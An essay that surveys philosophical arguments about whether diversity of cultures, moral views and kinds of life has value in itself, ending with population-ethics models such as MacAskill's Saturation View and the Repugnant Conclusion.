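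These too are reasons to think that diversity produces better results. Nguyen and Bailey distinguish the claim that moral diversity is the best we can manage with our limited minds from the bolder claim that it is ideal for beings like us. Even the bolder claim might be true only because of what the mixture achieves, just as moral trade makes different values useful to the people who have them. If one kind of person could notice every relevant reason, give comfort or criticism as needed, and be trusted to do so, most of the case for specialists would disappear.

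Nguyen and Bailey list one argument that doesn't depend on results, which they call "Diversity Acceptance": making room for autistic people, angry people and others who differ from the average is good in itself. The argument is attractive, but it concerns how to treat people who already exist. A society can owe its angry members acceptance without having any reason to ensure that the next generation includes angry people. Nguyen worries that the argument may offer the wrong kind of reason, and warns that their outline as a whole doesn't prove its conclusion.

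### Cultures that disappear

A culture combines tastes, moral views and customs, and people often want to preserve one even if its members would do better in another. Baum and Owe describe a thought experiment by the philosopher Neil Levy in which an assimilation machine turns members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority, painlessly and with their consent. Inuit people or Aboriginal Australians might enter it and come out as English-speaking Western liberals. They may well be better off, since they gain the advantages of belonging to the dominant culture. But once all of them have used the machine, their old culture no longer exists, and Levy thinks we feel that this is bad.

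If that feeling is sound, something matters besides how well people's lives go. But Levy applies Sober's argument about species to cultures. He argues that the world has so many cultures that losing one barely reduces their diversity, so the lost diversity can't explain why we mind so much. Baum and Owe find this plausible, but give the same reply they gave to Sober.

Two changes to the machine example can help separate a concern for diversity from a concern for particular cultures. Suppose the machine turned the Inuit into members of an invented culture that was as different from all the others as Inuit culture is. Diversity would stay the same, so anyone who still objected would have to care about Inuit culture in particular. Now suppose that only two cultures were left and the original machine was about to remove one. Someone who cared about diversity should find this far worse than losing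 one culture among thousands, but someone who valued each culture separately might find both losses equally bad.

A sense of injustice may also influence the reaction. Governments have often forced minorities to assimilate, and it is hard to forget this when imagining the Inuit entering a machine, however willing they are. Heyd notes that people often can't tell whether a culture is declining by itself or because of outside pressure. A fairer test would use a rich and secure people who had grown tired of their way of life. Many readers would probably feel less regret in that case, which would suggest that some of the original reaction was to an imbalance of power.

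Heyd considers respect for past achievement as a reason to preserve particular cultures. Earlier generations created languages, art and ways of life that mattered to them, and they hoped to pass these on. This reason doesn't apply to species, which evolved without anyone trying to make them. But Heyd doubts that people's attachment to a culture shows that their children need it too. Yiddish newspapers benefited Jewish immigrants to America from eastern Europe. Their children grew up reading English and had no interest in Yiddish papers, so it is hard to say that the papers' decline harmed them. Ordinary family life had much the same effect over a generation or two as Levy's machine would have.

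Heyd surveys several defences of cultural diversity and finds that most depend on its benefits to people. Bhikhu Parekh, for example, values neighbouring cultures because they help us to see the limits of our own. Joseph Raz denies that variety is valuable in itself, and defends multicultural societies because people need a culture in which to make meaningful choices. Heyd points out that this is a reason to protect existing cultures, but not to want more of them. Brian Barry and other critics of diversity ask who a more diverse world is supposed to be better for.

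Heyd also objects that any comparison of diversity depends on which differences we think matter. This makes it hard to rank cultures by how much they add to overall diversity, but it doesn't help the machine's defenders much. If everyone in the world joined one culture and nothing replaced the others, cultural diversity would fall on any reasonable way of counting.

Livermore avoids some of these problems by valuing the experiences that a culture makes possible rather than the culture itself. He thinks this view can support protecting endangered cultures and ways of life. As with species, losing one of two neighbouring cultures would matter little for diversity if their members had very similar experiences, even if their flags, dialects and festivals differed. Preserving a culture only as an archive of recordings and costumes wouldn't help either, because nobody would be living it.

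### Race and social policy

Patrick Shin thinks it would be absurd to care about the racial diversity of a group of violent bank robbers or of their hostages. He thinks race wouldn't matter in a group of philanthropists paying for disaster relief either. Baum and Owe disagree and think diversity has value in itself in all of these cases. They cite the legal scholar Sienho Yee, who writes that diversity in society is beautiful, glorious and special in itself, and they ask why that would stop being true during a robbery.

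Yee's statement is enthusiastic but gives no argument, so it can't do much to persuade Shin. A better reply is that a small value is easy to overlook beside a large one. During a bank robbery we care about whether people will die, and any value in the racial mix would be too slight to notice. The same reply applies to an example from Mathieu Bouville. Men greatly outnumber women in prison, so a government could make prisons more diverse by imprisoning more women. Baum and Owe agree that this would be wrong, but say it shows only that other things can outweigh diversity. Neither reply gives a reason to believe that diversity is good in itself. That reason has to come from cases like the space capsule.

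George Sher's objection to treating such values as more than personal taste makes most sense as a point about public policy. According to Heyd, Sher thinks that favouring members of a group in hiring or university admissions requires evidence of past discrimination against that group, and that a wish for diversity isn't enough. Somebody could accept this and still think a varied society is better in itself, because making society slightly more varied may be too small a good to justify rejecting a well-qualified applicant, which is a serious matter for that person.

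### What students want from other people

*Differentiating diversities* (Haidt, Rosenberg and Hom, 2001) reports three psychology studies at the University of Virginia on whether people treat moral diversity like demographic diversity. Demographic diversity covers features such as race, class and religion.

In the first study, 32 of the 35 members of an all-male fraternity rated how much diversity they wanted on 17 matters. They did this for the students at their university, for a ten-person seminar and for a roommate. A rating of 0 meant people just like themselves, and 9 meant as much difference as possible. The second study put almost the same questions to 39 students outside fraternities, 23 of them women. Averaging the published ratings for class, ethnicity and religion, and for views on abortion, gun control, the environment and affirmative action, gives these results:

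| Diversity wanted (0–9) | University | Seminar | Roommate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraternity: demographic | 6.2 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Fraternity: moral | 4.8 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Other students: demographic | 6.7 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Other students: moral | 4.7 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

Both groups wanted less moral diversity than demographic diversity in every setting. The fraternity members also judged 43 imaginary candidates for membership. Supporters and opponents of gun control both favoured candidates who agreed with them, but a member's own class or religion had no clear effect on whom he favoured.

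In the third study, Haidt and colleagues avoided the word "diversity" and asked 248 students how various facts about a stranger would affect their wish to meet. They randomly assigned each student to imagine either choosing a partner for a demanding course or going on a date, then scored reactions to people unlike the student from −3 (very reluctant) to +3 (very keen). For a study partner, differences in race, religion and class had almost no effect on average, while opposing views on abortion, gay rights or politics put students off. For a date, almost every kind of difference made students more reluctant, though they liked the idea of a rich partner. Across both settings, moral differences reduced the wish to interact significantly more than demographic ones did (F = 81, p < 0.001).

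Students may not always have acted on these answers. But they were willing to give unflattering ones, since 58 per cent of the white students said they would be more reluctant to date someone if they learned the person was Black. All three studies took place at one university about 25 years ago, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere or today.

The larger problem is that students rated how different from themselves they wanted others to be, not whether a world with more views would be better. People can dislike the company of those who disagree with them and still be glad that such people exist. Haidt and colleagues say that they haven't shown moral diversity to be bad, and that meeting people with other values might be good for students who don't want to. A survey that found students eager to meet their moral opponents wouldn't have shown that moral diversity is good in itself either.

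The results do bear on Schwitzgebel's argument, because he relies on readers to share his hopes for the distant planet. If people in daily life already treat moral differences differently from other kinds, he can't assume that someone who welcomes a mixture of races and religions will also welcome a mixture of moral codes. The students also wanted the most diversity in the seminar, where they could learn from it, which suggests they valued it at least partly for its usefulness. To test Schwitzgebel's claim directly, researchers would have to ask people about a planet they will never visit and vary only whether its inhabitants agree.

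### Valuing disagreement about value

Haidt and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to want moral diversity. Most philosophers hold that moral rules apply to everyone. Someone who values gender equality but thinks that others needn't is treating it as a personal taste. Someone who thinks that only people in their own culture need to value it is treating it as a custom. Haidt and colleagues conclude that a person who values tolerance but would rather live in a world where many people don't is either being incoherent or treating tolerance as a taste.

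That conclusion is too strong. A person can think that intolerance makes the world worse overall and also that a variety of moral views makes it better in one small respect, just as someone can deplore a war and admire the poetry that came out of it. Even if the variety makes the world better overall, no contradiction follows. Egan and Weatherson point out that "somebody ought to throw pies" can mean that it would be better if somebody did, without implying that any particular person ought to. Likewise, it could be better if somebody rejected tolerance, even though everyone has a duty to accept it.

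Another oddity is that supporters of moral diversity have some reason to be glad of opponents, because if everyone valued moral diversity, they would all agree on that point. Schwitzgebel ends his essay by imagining that some readers disagree, and answers, "Good!" His answer is consistent, but it is easier to welcome disagreement from blog readers than from people who want to force everyone into one way of life.

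The view that moral diversity is good in itself is hardest to accept when it gives people a reason to leave others in error. Suppose everybody except one man has come to see that cruelty to animals is wrong. He lives alone on an island with no animals, so his opinion affects nobody, and you could send him an honest argument that would convince him. If moral diversity is valuable in itself, you have some reason not to send it. Many people would feel no such reason and would think it better for him to know the truth. Yet if he were the last person alive who preferred accordion music to Bach, few of them would see any need to correct him, and some would be sorry if he changed his mind.

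## Why ordinary welfare theories favour copies of the best life

Someone may be sorry when the last accordion lover switches to Bach and still think the change is for the best, if he enjoys Bach more. On most theories that philosophers use to rank whole populations, there is nothing even to regret. These theories rank outcomes by how many lives there are at each level of welfare, so they rank a world of copies of the best life above a varied world.

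### Three lives at 8, 9 and 10

In Forethought's draft on ranking populations, MacAskill calls the varied world Variety and the world of copies Homogeneity. Everyone in Homogeneity is a copy of the best-off person in Variety, where the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Suppose each world has three people. In Variety, a sailor has a welfare of 8, a chemist 9 and a composer 10. Homogeneity has three copies of the composer, all at 10.

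Two widely accepted principles imply that Homogeneity is better. Pareto holds that an outcome is better if someone is better off in it and no one is worse off. Anonymity holds that two outcomes with the same number of lives at each welfare level are equally good. The argument has three steps:

1. Raise the sailor and the chemist to 10, but leave them a sailor and a chemist. Two people gain and nobody loses, so by Pareto the new world is better than Variety.
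2. Replace the sailor and the chemist with copies of the composer. There are three lives at 10 before and after the change, so by Anonymity the two worlds are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore as good as a world that is better than Variety, so it is better than Variety.

The usual rivals to the total view give the same result. Total welfare is 30 in Homogeneity and 27 in Variety, and average welfare is 10 and 9. Critical-level views count only each life's welfare above a set level. If that level is 5, the scores are 15 and 12. Someone who cares about equality should also prefer Homogeneity, because everyone in it has the same welfare.

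A person who values variety can accept the first step, because it improves two lives without making them any more alike, but should reject the second. Anonymity is attractive because it stops us from favouring people for who they are, but it also discards all information about what their lives are like. Forethought suggests a narrower principle, on which two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of lives of each kind at each welfare level. This still rules out favouring one sailor over another, but it doesn't imply that a composer can replace a sailor without loss.

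Pareto needs a similar restriction. If the sailor and the chemist could themselves turn into copies of the composer, Pareto would rank Homogeneity higher in a single step. The restricted version applies only when each person's kind of life stays the same. With both restrictions, the value of a world can still depend entirely on the lives in it.

### Cheap copies

For most of history this question was only theoretical, because nobody could copy the happiest person alive and a society made up only of composers would have run out of food. A civilisation that could copy digital minds would face neither obstacle, so the ranking of the two worlds would bear on what it should build.

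These theories favour such an extreme outcome because they assign no diminishing returns to copies. Suppose one kind of mind yields 10 units of welfare for each unit of energy and another yields 9.99. On the total view, each unit of energy spent on the second kind loses 0.01 units of welfare, so an advantage of one part in a thousand is enough to exclude every other kind of life. A farmer seldom faces such a choice, because good land runs out and the next field yields less. The billionth copy of a program can use no more energy than the first, and on the total view it adds just as much welfare.

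To show what would be lost, the draft describes an imagined moment of love or creative insight more wonderful than anything people have yet felt. Another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so the civilisation repeats that one almost endlessly and the first never happens. MacAskill finds this a tremendous loss. A defender of the total view can answer that something even better happens in its place each time. The example illustrates the disagreement vividly but gives the defender no new reason to change their mind.

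### Variety within a life

MacAskill's point that many people wouldn't choose to repeat their single best moment for ever is about one life. Forethought extends it to a whole population with a test that the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare proposed for impartial choices, in which you imagine that you will live every life in a world and ask which world you would choose. In Homogeneity, you would live the composer's life again and again, once for each person.

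In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) takes a more radical view of repetition. He accepts hedonism, the view that only pleasures and pains make a life go well or badly, but holds that a purely repeated pleasure, one that brings nothing new in how it feels, adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes as a whole. This helps him answer an old objection that hedonism would approve of a life fit for a pig. In the philosopher Fred Feldman's example, a man named Porky spends many years in a pigsty enjoying obscene activities with the pigs. He has no friends or knowledge, but he is never bored. Bramble thinks that such pleasures are less pleasurable than those of love, learning and art, and that they soon become repetitive.

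The philosopher Heathwood suggested giving Porky new farms, new animals and new equipment. Bramble doubts that this would help much, because Porky would mostly get the same pleasures from different sources. If he is right, changing the wallpaper in each composer's study wouldn't make a world of composers much more varied.

The obvious objection is that repeated pleasures do seem to benefit us. Mary enjoys the same coffee every morning, and it is hard to believe that this is worth nothing to her. Bramble answers that many apparent repeats contain something new, such as a different café or a better conversation, and that the others are useful because they relax us or keep us going. But suppose Mary drinks a cup exactly like a thousand earlier ones and dies in her sleep that night. The coffee has no time to do her any further good, so on Bramble's view it added nothing to her life. It seems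 more plausible that it added a little. A weaker view, on which repeats count for less, allows for this and still gives a reason to want variety.

Even Bramble's view counts against Homogeneity only if we extend it from one life to many. The composer's life may be full of new pleasures, and each copy feels every one of them for the first time.

That step is also less secure than it looks. People want some parts of their lives to stay the same. Many would choose one fifty-year marriage over ten five-year ones, but nobody concludes from this that all spouses should be alike. If our wish for constancy within a life doesn't extend to a population, our wish for variety may not either. MacAskill claims only that the comparison should have some weight, which seems fair.

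### Originals and replicas

Some things seem to matter more the first time. Forethought cites Michelangelo's *David*, which is worth more than any replica, and reaching the South Pole, which was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth. If the same is true of lives, each further copy of the composer adds less value than the one before.

The explanations for both examples don't extend to lives. Michelangelo carved the original statue, so it has a special history, as Napoleon's hat does. The first explorers to reach the Pole did something nobody knew how to do. If a computer started a billion copies of the composer at the same instant, none would be the original and none would have achieved less than the others.

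The draft also gives a version of the argument for people who think only welfare matters. On this version, the *David* was special because it made a new kind of experience possible, while the replicas mostly let people have that experience again. The argument then no longer depends on who made the statue or who came first. But it assumes that a new kind of experience is worth more than another instance of an old one, which a defender of Homogeneity denies.

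### Hurka's diminishing returns

Hurka's 1983 proposal expresses diminishing returns mathematically, though it applies them to people in general. Grill (2015) reports that Hurka began with Leibniz, Kant and Aquinas, who all seem to have valued preserving animal species, and extended the idea to humanity (*Mänsklighetens undergång ur ett befolkningsaxiologiskt perspektiv*, a Swedish article on human extinction). People go to great lengths to save the last few members of an endangered species simply because so few are left, and Hurka thought that similar reasoning might apply to people.

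In the simpler of his two versions, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a number that depends on its size:

V = f(n) × average welfare

Here f(n) rises more and more slowly as the number of people, n, grows. Suppose f(n) is 100n/(n + 100) and everyone has a welfare of 10. A hundred people are then worth 500, two hundred are worth 667, and no population is worth more than 1,000.

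This formula still favours copies. It depends only on the number of people and their average welfare, not on how varied their lives are, so three varied people score 26.2 and three composers score 29.1. It would favour variety only if the diminishing returns applied to each kind of life separately.

*Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (Sider 1991) describes a rule that shows how that could work. Sider lists the happy people in a population from best off to worst off and divides their welfare by a growing series of numbers: 1, r, r² and so on, where r is slightly more than 1. He applies the rule to everyone together, but we can apply it separately to each kind of life. With r at 1.01, three composers are worth 10 + 9.90 + 9.80, or 29.7, which is still more than the 27 of Variety. But the rule favours copies only in small groups. From 23 people upwards, a group of people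 who are all different and average 9 is worth more than the same number of composers, and no number of composers can be worth more than 1,010.

The rule also has to count copies across all of history. Grill notes that Hurka assigns a value to the population at each moment and then adds up those values. If we counted kinds of life that way, a civilisation could avoid the penalty by running its composers one after another, since each would be the only one alive at the time.

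One objection to Hurka's principle, which Sider reports, comes from the philosopher James Hudson. Suppose you can create a happy hermit who will never affect anyone else. Because Hurka's formula uses the average, adding him can make the world worse if he is less happy than most people. Whether you should create him could then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd. On Sider's rule, adding a happy person is always an improvement, but the Egyptians' happiness can still affect how much one hermit's welfare counts relative to another's.

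Applying the rule to each kind of life doesn't remove this feature. The hermit would count for less if Egypt had been full of people exactly like him. That is easier to accept than Hudson's result, because whether a life adds variety depends on what other lives there are.

*Revisiting variable-value population principles*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), describes a worse problem. They prove that a broad class of principles like Hurka's must either imply the Repugnant Conclusion (that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any number of excellent ones) or sometimes rank adding miserable people above adding happy ones. For example, suppose a million people have a welfare of 10 and f(n) has almost stopped rising. Adding another million people at 1 would lower the average to 5.5, while adding a thousand people at −10 would lower it only to 9.98, so Hurka's formula favours adding the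 thousand miserable people. The problem comes from using the average, and a rule that only discounts further copies of the same life needn't have it.

The principle may also make little practical difference. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, apply two leading views of this type to plausible estimates of how many people will ever live and how well. They also make the very weak assumption that adding happy people is at least sometimes an improvement. Both views then give results close to those of the total view. Diminishing returns for people in general are therefore unlikely to explain why a world of copies is bad.

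### Heteric welfarism

Livermore adds variety to a theory of welfare without committing to a formula. In his "heteric welfarism", from the Greek for "different", a world's value depends on how much well-being it contains, how fairly people share it, and how widely it is spread over different kinds of experience. He calls theories that leave out the last of these "homic", from the Greek for "same".

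Livermore's main argument compares variety with fairness. In a society where nobody minds inequality and an extra pound does as much good for a rich person as for a poor one, moving money from rich to poor would leave total well-being unchanged. Egalitarians would still think it made the society better, because they care about how well-being is distributed over people. Livermore cares in a similar way about how it is distributed over experiences, and thinks this distribution can matter even if nobody minds the sameness.

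His case Copied Colonies, in which a spacefaring society must choose between copied and unique founders, follows this pattern. He stipulates that the colonists don't mind having near-duplicates, since colonists who minded might think less of their life's work. He also measures welfare by pleasure or by people's actual preferences, which rules out the reply that the colonists are worse off because they ought to mind.

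Suppose the copying plan founds 120 colonies and the plan for unique colonies founds 100, with a million equally happy people in each. Someone who prefers the unique colonies overall must think their variety is worth more than the lives of 20 million more people in each generation. Livermore claims only that the unique colonies are better in one respect. He leaves open how much variety is worth, and whether there is a minimum level of variety below which no increase in population could make up for losing more.

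In the example of the sailor, the chemist and the composer, variety must be worth more than 3 units of welfare for Variety to be the better outcome. If equality also has value, variety must be worth even more, because the three composers are perfectly equal. Homogeneity therefore does better on welfare and equality, two of Livermore's three criteria.

Livermore also suggests that wanting more kinds of experience goes naturally with wanting more good lives, since both attitudes welcome more of what is good. He calls such views "affirming". This argument is weak, because adding a happy person adds happiness to the world, but replacing a composer with an equally happy sailor does not.

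A further difficulty comes from his two worlds of three people, in which the experiences X, Y and Z each occur three times. Whether one world is more varied depends, as we saw, on whether we compare experiences or whole lives. The worlds also differ in how much variety each person gets:

| | Everyone has X, Y, Z | One has X, Y, Z; one has X, Y, Y; one has X, Z, Z |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of experience in the world | 3 | 3 |
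| Kinds of life in the world | 1 | 3 |
| Kinds of experience in each life | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 2, 2 |

The second world has more kinds of life only because two people have less varied lives. Someone who came to value variety by thinking about their own life should therefore prefer the first world, where the lives are all the same. Livermore grants that the first world seems better from the individual's point of view. He sets this aside by supposing that a repeated experience is as good for the person as a new one, which Bramble would deny. The same choice arises for larger units, because each town in a world of identical towns could contain very different people.

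### Worse for someone and better for no one

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. In the small example, one person's welfare falls from 10 to 8, another's falls from 10 to 9, and the third's stays at 10.

In Forethought's responses to readers, MacAskill answers that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond what they do for people. That is true, but it won't trouble anyone who already thinks only welfare matters. The reply works better against egalitarians. Anyone who thinks equality is good in itself already accepts gains that benefit no one, because making the rich poorer without helping the poor increases equality.

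Thornley's objection also requires the same people to exist in both worlds. Copying is most likely when a civilisation is deciding which digital minds to create, and in that case it can choose variety without lowering anyone's welfare. If it creates a sailor with welfare 8 when it could have created another composer with welfare 10, the sailor can't complain, because otherwise she would never have existed. Defenders of Homogeneity can still say that the world would have contained more welfare with the composer, but not that variety has made someone worse off.

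The objection is stronger when the people already exist. Suppose the sailor and the chemist ask for a painless treatment that will turn them into copies of the composer and raise them both to 10, and suppose they survive the change. Someone who puts enough weight on variety has to say that the treatment would make the world worse, although both would gain and nobody would lose. That person could still let the sailor and the chemist decide for themselves, but this is an uncomfortable thing to tell two people who want to be happier.

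MacAskill has another reply, based on choices within a life. When you choose a varied life over one endlessly repeated best moment, some of your moments are less good than they could have been, and we don't think those moments have a grievance. But you also get to live the richer life they belong to, whereas the sailor at 8 never gets to be the composer. To remove this difference, MacAskill suggests treating all beings as parts of one collective person. He acknowledges that people who see no deep boundaries between persons can instead value each moment separately, which leads most naturally to the total view, so giving up the boundaries doesn't by itself favour variety.

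### People with rare lives

If rare kinds of life add more value, the people who live them may seem to count for more. Livermore imagines a medicine that can save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform group. The value of diversity is a reason to save the small group. People in the large group could fairly complain that they were going to die because too many others resembled them.

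Livermore considers whether people who didn't yet know their place in society would agree to such a rule, as they might agree to insurance against poverty. He concludes that they would have no reason to, since people with rare experiences could also be rich and powerful. He suggests instead that equal respect may outweigh diversity when we distribute medicine, but that diversity could matter more when a scarce fertility treatment affects who will be born.

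Giving diversity only a small weight doesn't solve the problem. The two groups are the same size, so even the smallest weight would decide who lived, unless equal respect required something like a coin toss. Livermore's distinction between saving people and creating them is more helpful. It applies well to digital minds, because a civilisation choosing between Variety and Homogeneity is mainly deciding whom to create. It applies less clearly to fertility treatment, because the would-be parents already exist, and some would go without a child because they are ordinary.

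Forethought warns that comparing whole lives may require us to help "weirdos" before "normies", even when the normies are worse off and would gain more. This is a major reason why MacAskill prefers to compare experiences. On that approach, a lighthouse keeper who has a very unusual life but spends most of it enjoying tea, novels and sunsets, as many other people do, would get no special priority. Someone whose experiences were rare would still get priority.

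One reader raised a related worry that if a billion people have similar, equally good lives, it might be best to give all new resources to one person, because the world has no wealthy tycoons yet. Forethought replies that higher welfare doesn't by itself make a life different in kind, and that inequality is never an improvement if variety stays the same. However, MacAskill accepts that an unequal world can be better if it is varied enough, and a tycoon's life would probably differ from other people's in ways besides how pleasant it was.

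### Copying whole communities

Another reader doubts that ordinary theories of welfare recommend copies of one person. How well your life goes may depend on what is around you. If friendship is part of a good life, and friendship with your own clone is worth less than friendship with someone different, then a crowd of identical composers won't all have a welfare of 10. The best world would then have to repeat whole communities. The reader finds this much less troubling, and thinks many copies of an improved Earth wouldn't obviously be worse than a more varied universe.

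This makes Homogeneity harder to build, but it doesn't affect the argument from Pareto and Anonymity, in which every copy is at 10 by assumption. The same argument applies to communities. If the best possible town has 10,000 residents, all different, a civilisation could run 100 million copies of it. There would then be a trillion people but only 10,000 kinds of life, when there might have been a trillion kinds.

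Copied Colonies is already a case of this type, since the founders within each colony all differ. Some people who dislike Homogeneity will feel little or no loss here. That would suggest they were mainly worried that living among copies would be bad for the copies, which is a worry about welfare. Others, like Livermore, will still mind, and their objection must be to the repetition. Livermore has to assume that his colonies remain very similar over long periods, but a million people making their own choices might diverge. Identical software would remain similar if it started from the same state and received the same inputs.

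## The Saturation View, a welfare theory that rewards variety

Livermore thinks repetition makes a world worse but doesn't say how much value each repeat loses. Forethought's draft on ranking populations gives an exact formula. MacAskill published the draft in April 2026 and is developing it into an academic paper with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He calls the theory the Saturation View. On this view, an experience adds less value when many similar experiences exist, and the total value of any group of similar experiences has an upper limit. Adding copies brings the total closer to that limit without ever reaching it.

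### Lighting a colour wheel

MacAskill pictures the possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel, with a tiny lamp above each point. Each happy experience sends current to the lamp above its own kind and to the lamps nearby. Each extra bit of current brightens a lamp less than the last, and no lamp can exceed a certain brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness of its wheel. A billion copies of one life would light one patch brightly and leave the rest dark. Suffering lights a second wheel in the same way, and its brightness counts against the world.

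The full theory replaces the wheel with these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | The landscape, or set of all types of experience; t and s are particular types |
| d(t, s) | The distance between two types, which is smaller the more alike they are |
| μ | A measure of how large each region of the landscape is |
| u | The welfare of an experience, positive or negative |
| f(u) | The strength of an experience with welfare u; by default, just the size of u |
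| R(u) | The reach of an experience, or the distance at which its effect falls to zero |
| κ | The fall-off, which drops from 1 at the experience's own type to 0 at the edge of its reach |
| I⁺(s), I⁻(s) | The intensity at s, or all the positive (or negative) welfare at and near s |
| φ | The saturation function, which turns intensity into illumination (brightness) |
| C(s) | The cap, or how much value there is at s when it is fully lit |
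| V | The value of the world |

An experience of type t adds f(u) × κ(d(t, s)/R(u)) to the intensity at type s. Suppose the reach R(u) is 10 and the fall-off κ is a straight line. An experience with a welfare of 8 then adds 8 to the intensity at its own type, 4 at a type 5 units away, and nothing at a type 10 or more units away. I⁺(s) is the sum of the contributions from all the good experiences, and I⁻(s) is the sum from all the bad ones.

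The saturation function φ starts at 0 and always rises, but it gets flatter as intensity grows and never passes 1. The value of the world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

where each integral adds up the illumination over the whole landscape. The caps must have a finite total, so there is a limit to how good or bad a world can be. Forethought's draft also requires that no type can reach the whole landscape, so a monoculture always falls short of the upper limit by at least some fixed amount.

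Welfare isn't part of an experience's type, since the same kind of bicycle ride could be pleasant or wonderful. Making a good experience better without changing its type always improves the world. The view therefore keeps the restricted version of Pareto.

### A model with nine types

MacAskill illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid in which each cell is a type of life. The eight outer types have welfare at least 0.01 above or below zero, and the central type has welfare closer to zero. A life of an outer type shares its welfare equally among its own cell and every cell touching it, including diagonally, so the welfare of a corner life is spread over four cells and that of an edge life over six. A life of the central type affects only its own cell. All the caps are 1, and φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives an illumination of 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

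In Forethought's example, there are four lives. Two are red, a corner type, with welfare 3 and 5. One is purple, the edge type next to red, with welfare 6. The last is turquoise, another corner type, with welfare −4. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The red lives have a total welfare of 8, which adds 2 to each of four cells.
2. The purple life adds 1 to each of six cells, including all four that red reaches. Four cells now have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1.
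3. The positive illumination is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5, or 4.
4. The turquoise life adds a negative intensity of 1 to each of four cells, so the negative illumination is 4 × 0.5, or 2.
5. The world is worth 4 − 2, or 2.

The same rules show how much variety is worth:

| World | Value |
|---|---|
| 60 units of welfare in one edge type | 5.45 |
| 600 units in the same edge type | 5.94 |
| 60 units spread equally over the eight outer types | 7.71 |

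Creating ten times as many copies adds about half a unit of value, while spreading the original welfare over more types adds more than two. Copies of an edge type can never be worth 6, however many there are, but 20 units of welfare spread equally over the outer types are worth 6.04.

Saturation happens much faster in the nine-cell model than MacAskill intends. He thinks a realistic landscape would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, and that copies should count almost in full until their number is huge. One function with this property is φ(x) = x/(1 + x^k)^(1/k), where a larger k keeps the curve nearly straight for longer. With k at 10, an intensity of 0.5 gives an illumination within about one part in 10,000 of 0.5, while the function in the nine-cell model gives only 0.33.

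### Exact copies

A more radical objection to a world of copies is that exact copies might add nothing. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). In the blogger Scott Alexander's story "Answer to Job", God relies on something like Unification when he explains that two people in perfect bliss are just one person.

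Unification rules out a monoculture of exact copies even on the total view, but Forethought's responses to readers explain why MacAskill decided not to rely on it. If someone changed the colour of an object in the background, the copy would become a new experience and count in full. The best future could then be a vast number of almost identical lives with trivial differences, which is hardly what people who object to monoculture want. The three views compare as follows:

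| | Total view with Duplication | Total view with Unification | Saturation View |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second exact copy adds | As much as the first | Nothing | Almost as much as the first |
| A copy with one trivial change adds | As much as the first | As much as the first | Almost as much as the first |
| One more copy in a saturated region adds | As much as the first | Nothing | Almost nothing |

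Bostrom argues for Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would not be wrong, because the copy would add no pain. Torturing someone would also be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of their brain state existed in another galaxy. Unification would also mean that your brain might produce experiences for only two minutes tonight, while it was in a state found nowhere else.

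He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. In a large enough universe, some observers will mismeasure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. We trust a reading of 2.7 kelvin over one of 3.1 because far more observers get the right reading. If identical experiences counted only once, the right reading might be no more common than the wrong one.

Counting copies can still be difficult. Bostrom imagines slicing every wire of a conscious computer lengthwise and putting insulation between the halves. He thinks that one mind becomes two when the insulation goes in, because the halves can then run independently. He argues that if the insulation sometimes leaks, the number of experiences can be fractional. This matters for both the Saturation View and the total view, because both depend on how much experience a computer produces. But the Saturation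 View doesn't depend on Unification. Even if a billion copies have a billion experiences, the last can be worth less than the first.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, enough lives barely worth living are better than any number of excellent ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that this Repugnant Conclusion is hard to avoid. His argument starts with a world of excellent lives. In a second world, those people are all slightly happier, and there are also a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This seems no worse, since the original people gain and the additional people are glad to be alive. In a third world, the same people share welfare equally, at a level slightly above the second world's average. This seems better than the second world, because both total welfare and equality are higher. But if the second world has enough additional people, everyone's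 life in the third is barely worth living.

Forethought's draft blocks the last step. A person who values variety should accept that step only if every type of life remains. In the nine-cell model this is impossible, because lives barely worth living all belong to the central type, and making everyone's life barely worth living would eliminate the other eight types. However many such lives there are, they occupy only one cell and are worth less than 1 in total. A world with enough excellent lives of every outer type is worth almost 9.

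The nine-cell model avoids the Repugnant Conclusion too easily. In the model, a single life of an edge type with a welfare of 2 is worth 1.5, so one moderately happy person outweighs any number of people whose lives are barely worth living, which few critics of the total view would accept.

The full theory makes a much weaker claim, that some world of excellent lives is better than every world of barely good ones. A smaller population of excellent lives can still rank below a vast number of barely good ones. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, for a total of 10¹², while the region for barely good lives can hold value of up to 10²⁰. If copies count almost in full until a region is crowded, 10¹⁶ lives at 0.001 are worth about 10¹³, ten times as much as the excellent lives. So if MacAskill is right that saturation is slow, his view may still prefer the barely good lives in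 cases like this, and it avoids that conclusion only when the population of excellent lives is large and varied enough.

### Livermore's Big World

Livermore suggests that sameness is part of what repels people about the Repugnant Conclusion. The philosopher David Heyd asked what is good about a world "swarming" with people whose lives are barely worth living, and Livermore notes that the word suggests insects. MacAskill similarly notes that in Parfit's best-known example, people do little but listen to Muzak and eat potatoes. The argument does not require people with such lives to be alike.

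Livermore separates sameness from low welfare by comparing two worlds. In Small World, a hundred thousand people have very fulfilling and varied lives. Big World has many more people and more total welfare. Their lives are just as varied but barely worth living, with many setbacks and few happy moments. Livermore doesn't find it obviously repugnant to prefer Big World.

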